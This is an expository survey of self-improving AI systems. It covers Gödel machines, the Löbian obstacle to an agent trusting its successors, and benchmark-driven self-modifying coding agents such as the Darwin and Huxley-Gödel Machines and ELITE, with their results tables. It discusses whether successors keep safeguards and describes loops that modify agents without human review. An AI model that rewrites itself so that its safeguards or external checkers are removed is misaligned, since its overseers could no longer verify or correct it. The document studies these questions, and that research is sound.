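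Steunebrink believed that the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved. He was still working on a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, which the proofs would need as axioms. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally rely on the assumption that the thing they reason about stays the same while they run, but here it included the prover's own changing state.

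So the part that could carry out a rewrite worked, but the part that would decide whether to accept one was unfinished. Nobody is known to have completed a Gödel machine since, so there are no results on how many useful changes would pass its test or how long the proofs would take.

Steunebrink had his own doubts about starting such a program and waiting for it to bring about the singularity. He expected people would have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting a growing AI system, much as they do with children. He also co-authored the AERA report, and said he was hedging his bets by working on both approaches.

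### Proof in recent work

Recent work has added more to the theory than to the implementation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that its self-improvement procedure is equivalent to the Gödel machine and has the same guarantee of optimality. If so, the guarantee depends on the same kind of proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving a change increases utility does not prove that the system can solve problems that were previously out of its reach. For example, a rewrite that does the same work in half the time may be provably useful but extend the system's abilities very little.

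Moser and colleagues wrote their main theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Those theorems are about filters in general and don't show that any particular change is useful. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) combines Lean with agents that modify themselves. Lean is an unusually reliable evaluator because it can establish that an agent's answer to a mathematical problem is correct. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the latest change to the agent will help with the next problem.

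Most practical systems based on language models have abandoned proof and test their changes instead, according to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026). In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to keep part of the guarantee that proof would give. The user sets a limit on the chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and the system divides this limit among its tests. With a limit of 5%, the first test could have a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth test, the chance would be only about 0.005%, so a real improvement would need much stronger evidence to pass than it would at the first. The limit holds only if each test is statistically valid, and Wu and colleagues tried the method only in numerical and synthetic experiments.

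## Why a system cannot easily prove its successor trustworthy

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile before making it. If the new program can also rewrite itself, the proof has to cover changes that nobody has designed yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs. The agent cannot simply reason that whatever its successor proves is true and that the successor's actions will therefore be good, because a theorem of mathematical logic rules this out.

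### Approving actions that nobody can foresee

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The agent can't rely on predicting their actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as they are. This is how their argument is summarised in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge.

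People already approve machines this way. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and would choose its moves well.

The word "tiling" in the 2013 title refers to a pattern that repeats from one version of an agent to the next. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so a safeguard that an agent would remove given the chance does not tile.

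To see the difficulty, call the first agent the parent. It reasons in a formal theory $T$, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, meaning here that the action serves its goal. The successor follows the same rule in a theory $S$. Write $\Box_S\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $S$". The parent's case for building the successor is then:

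1. If the successor takes an action $b$, it has proved $b$ safe, so $\Box_S\,\text{Safe}(b)$.
2. If there is a proof in $S$ that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe: $\Box_S\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by examining the successor's code. The second line expresses trust in the successor's proofs, and the parent must prove it in $T$ for every action the successor might take. Since the successor should reason at least as well as the parent, the obvious choice is to let it use the same theory, $S = T$.

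### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this choice fails. His theorem applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. With $\vdash$ for "proves", it states:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,\ \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In words, a theory can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable in this theory, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

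*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three conditions, together with sentences that refer to themselves:

- Necessitation: if $T$ proves a statement, $T$ also proves that the statement is provable.
- Axiom K: $T$ proves that if "$\varphi$ implies $\psi$" and $\varphi$ are both provable, so is $\psi$.
- Axiom 4: $T$ proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that the statement is provable.

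The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Each line below is a theorem of $T$, and $\Box$ is short for $\Box_T$:

1. $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the construction of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, from line 2 by axiom K.
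4. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, by axiom 4.
5. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, the assumption that a proof of $\varphi$ can be trusted.
7. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, from lines 5 and 6.
8. $\psi$, from lines 1 and 7.
9. $\Box\psi$, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. $\varphi$, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument holds for any $\varphi$, so if $T$ could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, it would also prove "0 = 1". A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy.

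When $S = T$, the parent can therefore prove that it may trust a proof of $\text{Safe}(b)$ only if it can prove $\text{Safe}(b)$ itself. It would have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It can't even use this argument to rule out an action it can prove unsafe. Suppose $T$ proves that cutting the power is unsafe. The successor would cut the power only if it found a proof in $T$ that doing so is safe, which would make $T$ inconsistent. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that $T$ is consistent, which it can't do because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

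Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length. If that limit is fixed, the parent could in principle examine every string of symbols up to that length and see which ones are proofs. But with 50 symbols and a limit of 100, there are about $10^{170}$ strings, too many to examine, and the parent would again be doing the successor's work itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which covers searches of limited length.

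### Trust that runs down

The parent can endorse its successor's proofs if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axioms "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every statement $\varphi$, and let $T_2$ add the same axioms about $T_1$. Now take three agents:

| Agent | Theory | Whose proofs it can endorse |
|---|---|---|
| A | $T_2$ | B's and C's |
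| B | $T_1$ | C's |
| C | $T_0$ | Those of no successor that also uses $T_0$ |

A can build B, and B can build C, but C has no general argument for building another agent that reasons as well as it does. The chain either stops there or continues with agents that use still weaker theories.

The loss matters even before the chain ends. A program might search for a proof of "0 = 1" in Peano arithmetic and shut down the power grid if it finds one. B can prove that this program will never shut down the grid, because B's axioms imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent. C can't prove this, so it would refuse to run the program. C may be faster than B and have better ideas, but it can't justify some actions that B could.

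A designer could start higher, with $T_{100}$ for a hundred generations, but would have to fix that number in advance. Extending the numbering past the whole numbers with infinite ordinals lets the first agent decide later how many generations it needs, but every descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

### Repairs that keep proof

The 2013 paper also describes infinite chains of agents that avoid the decline. In two of its constructions, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these two constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

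Benja Fallenstein proposed one approach, called parametric polymorphism. All the agents use one theory, which contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. Each agent proves that the next $\kappa$ steps will be safe, rather than that it will be safe forever. The theory includes a limited form of trust: if it proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is greater than 0, then the same statement holds for $\kappa - 1$.

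That is just enough to approve a successor. The parent proves that its own next step is safe. The successor will have proved safety for $\kappa$ steps, which the parent may count as $\kappa - 1$ steps. Adding the parent's own step brings the total back to $\kappa$. The next generation can repeat the argument in the same theory, so the logic never gets weaker. The argument is not circular, because the axioms for each value of $\kappa$ depend only on those for smaller values, and no trust is required when $\kappa$ is 0.

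The drawback is that the agent's goal has to be compatible with a countdown. Designers who accept the theory for every value of $\kappa$ can conclude that the agents will be safe forever, but the agents can't prove this themselves. According to a reply to an internal review for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, the idea was peer-reviewed and presented at a conference in 2014. The reviewer had believed that it had not appeared in peer-reviewed work.

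*Paradoxes of rational agency* also suggests more restrictive options. A designer could forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs. The parent can check each proof without trusting the successor, but it has to remain in charge of every decision. Alternatively, the designer could restrict which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces truth with a notion of what a reasoner may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences, and it offers two new logics of knowledge and belief. But an agent that gives up a standard principle also loses the inferences that depend on it, and designers have to decide whether the agent can still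 reason well enough to be useful.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong when each agent trusts the next without demanding a justification. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a button, at any time. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave the job to an identical successor.

The agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. It trusts the successor's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to the successor. The successor and every later agent reason the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

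The agents in this chain need not contradict themselves, because at every step a later agent could still press the button. But each has proved that the button will eventually be pressed, which is false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that agents who trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents who trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and put tasks off forever.

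Trust in a proof is not always empty in this way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, each one's cooperation depends on finding the same proof. The bounded form of Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists if the search limit is high enough, so both cooperate. Acting on the proof makes its conclusion true here, unlike in the case of the agents with the button, where it makes the conclusion false.

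Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox if the goal is to press the button within $\kappa$ further steps. The agent doesn't know that $\kappa$ is greater than 0, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable and has to press the button immediately. But this also prevents the agent from waiting when waiting would be better.

### Trust in degrees

Human designers rarely have proofs and trust their work only to some degree. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that gives its successor's conclusions a 99% chance of being true never assumes that a proof guarantees truth, so the argument lacks a premise it needs.

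Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave the best-developed account of such trust in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities act like prices in a market, and the reasoner sets them so that no efficient trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Among the consequences is a form of self-trust. If $P_n$ gives its probabilities on day $n$ and $m$ is a suitable later day, then roughly

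$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

The reasoner considers a statement at least about 90% likely, conditional on later considering it more than 90% likely. It doesn't need to know how it will reach that later view, so this is trust in a reasoner with more time to think.

But the result holds only in the limit, with no guarantee of how soon the trust becomes reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also concerns a single reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. A self-improving system needs to know whether to trust a successor with a different design, and it needs to know what that successor will do as well as what it will believe.

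Demski and colleagues try to extend trust to decisions. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In the simplest case, where the agent chooses its whole policy at once, they show that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its utility. It could do equally well without self-modification by behaving from the start as the modified agent would.

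They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future action in one calculation never has to trust anyone. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too, so it would benefit from modifying itself to choose green both times. To prove that this agent also would not choose to modify itself, they have to assume that such failures don't occur. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

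The theorems' condition on outward behaviour also excludes much of the purpose of self-improvement, because if only behaviour matters, an agent gains nothing by reaching the same decision with less computation. The theorems therefore show when an agent would leave itself unchanged, but give little guidance on how it could choose a better design.

### How far the obstacle limits real systems

Löb's theorem would not stop a system that changes itself on grounds other than proof, as Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent did. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proof because it seemed to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor, and they hoped the lessons would carry over to more realistic agents.

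It is uncertain whether the obstacles to proofs will also block practical systems that reason robustly. The review for Open Philanthropy attributed to MIRI the belief that they will, but the reply was that this didn't quite capture MIRI's view.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents a more basic objection. Proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on observation, but a proof that an action will achieve something in the world depends on assumed probabilities. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. On this view, an agent that accepts only proofs gives up many useful actions and gains little security.

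This objection is convincing for claims about the environment but weaker for claims about code, such as whether a new version keeps a particular safeguard, because a program's text is much better understood than the world it acts in.

The number of changes is another argument for requiring something close to proof. Engineers who are 99% sure of a design can reasonably go ahead and correct mistakes as they appear. But small risks of a fatal error add up over a long series of changes. If a system made a billion changes with independent risks, the risk for each change could be no more than about one in 1.4 billion for the system to have at least an even chance of avoiding such an error. Testing alone could hardly establish a risk that low. However, the calculation assumes that nobody can correct the errors and that the system has to make that many changes without outside review.

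Moser and colleagues show that tests can also fail to protect a chain of successors without any chance errors. In a version of their example, a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to get any credit under a time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, all of which pass the test, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

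In practice, designers can avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker outside the system. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should supply a proof with each modification. If a fixed checker examines these proofs, the system doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, because its designers have taken responsibility for that. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, similarly prefers to study learning systems with a fixed top level, which might still become very powerful, but grants that the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

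The drawback of keeping part of a system fixed is that the system can't improve that part, as with the code that Lenat protected in Eurisko. If the system can revise that part too, earlier assurances may no longer hold. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to an improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results.

### What a successor's new abilities require

A fixed checker also lets an outside observer compare two versions of a system. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) asks what must have changed when a successor can complete tasks that its predecessor couldn't. A higher score doesn't answer this question, because the successor may only be finding the same solutions more often.

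In Lu's framework, an agent submits an answer with a record of its work, and a checker decides whether to accept the submission. The agent's permissions determine which records are admissible. Its "native reach" is the set of tasks for which an acceptable submission exists under its default permissions. Its "closure frontier" is the larger set of tasks for which an acceptable submission exists under some permissions the protocol allows.

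Lu proves that a successor's native reach stays inside the predecessor's frontier if two conditions hold:

- for each task, the successor's checker accepts an answer with a given record only if the old checker would accept some answer with that record
- the old protocol could have permitted every record that the successor may submit by default

If a task is within the successor's native reach, some admissible record leads to acceptance. The two conditions imply that the old protocol could have permitted that record and that the old checker would have accepted an answer with it, so the task was already inside the old frontier. A task outside the old frontier must therefore involve a record that the old protocol forbade, or one with which the old checker would have accepted no answer. Moving a check from the permissions to the checker doesn't count as progress, because the same submissions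 pass.

Lu illustrates this with an agent that repairs small logic programs. Each program is a tree whose nodes combine true-or-false inputs with AND, OR or XOR. One search method tried candidate repairs in a fixed order. The other used each failure to skip candidates that would fail in the same way. Over 36,864 paired runs, the results were:

| Inputs | Nodes the agent may edit | Tasks it can solve | Average checks without feedback | Average checks with feedback |
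|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest level | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Lowest level | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

Feedback cut the number of checks by up to 99% but didn't let the agent solve any new tasks. The total work fell by less, because the agent still had to filter the candidates itself. Only wider permissions made new tasks solvable. For example, no program under the old permissions can output 1 exactly when all the inputs in the first half are 1 or all those in the second half are 1, because those permissions fix the top node as AND. If the first half is all 1s and the second all 0s, the program should output 1. But the second half of the tree outputs 0 whichever operations it uses, so the whole program outputs 0.

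Lu calls the central criterion elementary, and the experiment involved no neural network. The result doesn't limit how much a system can improve in practice, because searching better within the same frontier may be extremely valuable. The result also assumes that the checker accepts only correct answers. A system that had to prove this about its own reasoning would again face the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

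If a randomized checker is right at least two-thirds of the time on every submission, running it repeatedly and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable without changing which tasks it accepts. With 101 independent runs, the chance of error is below 0.4%. An AI model used as a judge may not meet this condition, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Finally, Lu separates what a successor can do from whether it is the better version to deploy. A successor may have a wider frontier but perform worse in use, or score higher without being able to complete any new task. Lu accepts a score as evidence for choosing a successor only if the chance of a false selection is limited over the whole series of choices. One way to do this is to compare the versions on fresh tasks and allow for differences between the tests and real use.

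## Keeping changes that score well on benchmarks

A designer who can't prove that a change is useful can test the changed system on a set of tasks and keep the change if the system does well. A good score doesn't guarantee that the system will do well on other tasks, but the designer needs no axioms about the world and can finish the test within hours.

### From proof to trial

In 2013, Nivel and colleagues contrasted their system AERA with the Gödel machine and argued for testing changes rather than proving in advance that they will help. AERA judges a change by its observed effect on performance. If a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system writes a small model of what might have caused the surprise and tries it out. The new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until evidence for it accumulates. AERA deletes models that lead to bad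 results and replaces them with several candidates. Nivel and colleagues expected the remaining models to be "the best available - not the best possible", and they warned that a deceptive environment could make the changes useless.

AERA, like the success-story algorithm, learns from a single continuous life. But a designer can copy a coding agent and give the old and new versions the same tasks. Each version can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents a broken version from doing damage outside it. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the tasks in advance, and scores on them are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the usefulness the designer wants.

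The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system of this kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a meta-agent that generates other agents. The system updates the meta-agent according to a "meta-utility" derived from the resulting solutions, so an improver scores well if what it produces is good. This measures usefulness as the ability to make improvements, but it isn't circular, because the score ultimately depends on ordinary tasks.

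Zhang and colleagues object that such a score doesn't always reflect the skills that self-improvement requires. For example, a program might be good at improving timetables but poor at editing itself. They chose programming tasks for their own system because editing its own code is a programming task. Their key assumption is that an agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark will also be better at modifying itself.

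### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then produces a new agent in each of 80 rounds, as follows:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from its archive of earlier versions. An agent's chance of selection rises roughly in proportion to its benchmark score and falls as it has more children that can still edit code.
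2. Diagnose failures. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. Edit the code. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
5. Store. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

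Suppose, as a simplification of the real rule, that the first step selects an agent with probability proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while an agent that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3. The lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to become the next parent because the system has not yet explored what it leads to. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

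The acceptance rule in the last step is lenient. An agent that scores far below its parent still enters the archive if it works. Most of the selection happens in later rounds, when the system chooses parents and seldom picks agents with low scores.

The archive reduces the harm from mistakenly accepting a bad agent, because only that agent's descendants inherit its faults and the search can go back to any earlier agent. A bad agent still uses up a round of work and a set of tests.

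Testing uses the most resources, so Zhang and colleagues tested promising agents more extensively than others. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, an agent attempted 140 more tasks if it solved over 40% of its first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. One run still took about two weeks.

### Its results, and what happens without the archive

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark scores give a better estimate of the improvement, because the search had favoured agents that did well on those 50 tasks.

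A human programmer might have made many of the changes. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also added a selection step of its own, in which it made several attempts at a task and used another language model to choose the best one.

Some of the gains carried over to a different language model and to different benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent and the best one with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best scored 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

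Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements to later agents could not make them better at writing modifications. Scores rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off. This is close to a direct test of recursion, and the result suggests that accepted changes in the full system helped produce later ones.

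The second ablation removed the archive and started each round from the latest version that could still edit code. This system made very little progress on SWE-bench, because it kept versions that worked badly as long as they could edit code, and one poor change made every later improvement harder.

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model's weights fixed, and its agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. People chose the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite their own training procedures, but they left this out because training a language model takes so much computing.

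Solving tasks was also less closely linked to self-modification on Polyglot than on SWE-bench, because one language model wrote the modifications and another, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved the test tasks. A higher Polyglot score showed that the new code helped o3-mini solve the tasks, but was only indirect evidence that it would help the other model edit agents.

### Scoring a whole lineage

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that built only on the highest scorer would not have built on either of them.

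The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by scoring an agent's whole line of descent. Its name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as the combined performance of the descendants in an agent's clade.

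Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent attempts 60 tasks and that the system simply pools the results within each clade:

| | Tasks the agent solves | Tasks its three children solve | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 30 | 24, 21 and 27 | 102 of 240 (43%) |
| Agent Y | 24 | 33, 30 and 36 | 123 of 240 (51%) |

X solves problems better than Y but has worse descendants, so ranking agents by their own scores would put X first, while ranking them by clade scores would put Y first.

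*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports the original work's theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, a system with access to every agent's true clade score could simulate a Gödel machine. This makes sense because the Gödel machine's target theorem also counts a change's effect on all later changes. But the true score depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate it from those it has produced so far. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore calls the method an approximation to the Gödel machine.

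This kind of estimate is least reliable for new agents, which have few or no descendants. It also credits an ancestor with everything its descendants achieve, as the success-story algorithm does when it counts later reward in favour of earlier changes. A parent's clade score therefore rises even if its child makes a useful change that had nothing to do with the parent's design.

Ren and colleagues compared the two machines from the same starting agent, with the same language model and about 800 task runs each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached an average of 88.3% over three runs and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, a difference of one task. With another language model and one run each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 48.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine finished in 16 hours instead of 43, but it did more work in parallel.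 Clade scores are a sensible answer to a real problem, but this comparison doesn't show that they lead to better agents.

Another way to use an archive is to learn from several lineages at once. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mendel Gödel Machine, which compares records of two agents from different lineages working on the same task and uses the differences to guide changes to one of them. These records can show what a successful agent did differently from one that failed, which benchmark scores alone would not show.

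### AIDE²

Weco, a company that makes research agents, applied a similar loop to machine-learning research in July 2026. Its agent AIDE writes a program, runs it, and refines the most promising attempts. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, writes in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that the company's new system, AIDE², adds an outer loop that rewrites the research agent itself.

The outer loop chose changes by a score that the inner agent could not see. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the outer loop took the inner agent through seven versions in eight days without human attention. The resulting agent outperformed one that people had tuned by hand for two years. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports about 100 outer steps. If the seven versions were the changes the loop kept, it kept about one in fourteen.

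Weco describes this as "Level-1" recursive self-improvement. The inner agent clearly improved, but the process was recursive only if a better inner agent also led to better rewrites. That would happen if the inner agent took over some of the outer loop's work. If the outer loop stayed the same and only modified the inner agent, the setup would resemble the first ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed agent wrote every modification.

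The evidence is also thin. AI Agent Store (2026) noted later in July that the code and reproduction materials were pending. The comparison with two years of hand-tuning uses calendar time, and people who tune an agent for that long normally do other things as well.

### Self-improvement without task tests

All these systems have to run each new agent on tasks or research problems before deciding what to build on. Ren and colleagues question whether this is necessary. In their method, Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), a language model decides what to keep by reading code.

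Each of ten generations begins with the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. The language model proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness in the code. Seven copies of the agent then implement one proposal each. Simple scripts reject any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools, or has changed files it wasn't allowed to change.

The model then checks which of the surviving changes complement each other, overlap or conflict. It selects a few and reimplements them in a single successor, which replaces the current agent only if it passes further checks, such as whether it handles tool calls in the right order. None of these steps uses results from benchmark tasks.

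In one generation, one copy of the agent had changed the command tool to report when a command failed, and another had changed it to read very long output without hanging. The model combined the two changes. In a local check, the new tool returned all 100,000 lines of output and the correct failure code, while neither copy's version could do both.

The main results come from three runs of each method with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

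| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during the search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

ELITE almost matched the other two methods on SWE-bench Pro, even though they had used the 60 test tasks to guide their search. The other two benchmarks are a fairer comparison because no method had used them. On those benchmarks, ELITE gained 9 and 5 percentage points, while the other methods ended close to where they started. ELITE also cost about $8 a run, compared with $45 and $30 for the others.

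With the language model Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 48.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but it again did best on the other two benchmarks. Those two have only 50 tasks each, so a single task changes the score by two percentage points.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to other benchmarks. One explanation is that the original agent solved only 14.2% of Polyglot, so almost any better tool would help it on every benchmark, whereas the later agent already solved 64%. But ELITE started from the same later agent and still found changes that helped on other benchmarks, so a search guided by task scores must have missed some general improvements.

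### Selection by reading code

Ren and colleagues show that an agent can improve without task tests inside the loop, but not that it can improve without selection, because they instruct the model to select heavily. They first ask it for the most promising improvements. Later they tell it to "shortlist one to three compatible children with the strongest behavioral mechanisms" and to reject parts that are redundant, incomplete or speculative. In the run they examined most closely, the successors included the main idea from 25 of the 41 proposals that had passed the first checks.

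The model can keep the useful part of a change while removing a flaw in it. One copy of the agent had learned to make an edit even when the text it was looking for didn't match exactly. When asked to replace a setting called "timeout_s", which wasn't in the file, it replaced "timeout_ms" instead. The model kept the inexact matching but allowed only differences in trailing spaces, which removed the error.

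Most of the proposals were also good before any selection. In the first generation that led to an accepted update, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.0% for their parent, and the seventh scored 3.3%. When this many proposals are good, even a weak filter can produce steady gains, as people who rely on a designer's foresight would predict.

Some filter is still necessary, because a few programs that no longer run properly can outweigh many improvements. In the seventh copy, Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that check whether the code works but kept the model's judgement. The system ended with an average of 52.0% over the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

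Other variants show how much the remaining steps contribute:

| How the system chose the next agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one change and keep it if it works | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Model picks the best of seven copies | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Model compares the copies in pairs | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Best score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
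| Model combines changes (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The first variant builds each round on the latest version that works, which is almost the same rule as the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine made very little progress without its archive in 2025, but the first variant gained nearly 22 points on SWE-bench Pro. Better proposals probably explain most of the difference, though the prompts and tasks also differed. The first variant gained nothing on the other two benchmarks, so comparing and combining changes seems to matter most for improvements that are useful elsewhere.

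Task tests still gave the highest score on the benchmark that supplied them, so they are the better choice for anyone who cares only about tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro. The variant that compared copies in pairs shows the risk of relying on a model's opinion. It finished 18 points below the starting agent on Polyglot, and nothing in the loop revealed the loss. Every variant in the table except full ELITE was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

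ELITE also accepted some harmful changes. In one run, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but two of the five lowered it. Ren and colleagues found this by testing the versions after the run ended. The same language model proposes, judges and combines the changes, so a weakness it doesn't recognise can get past all three steps.

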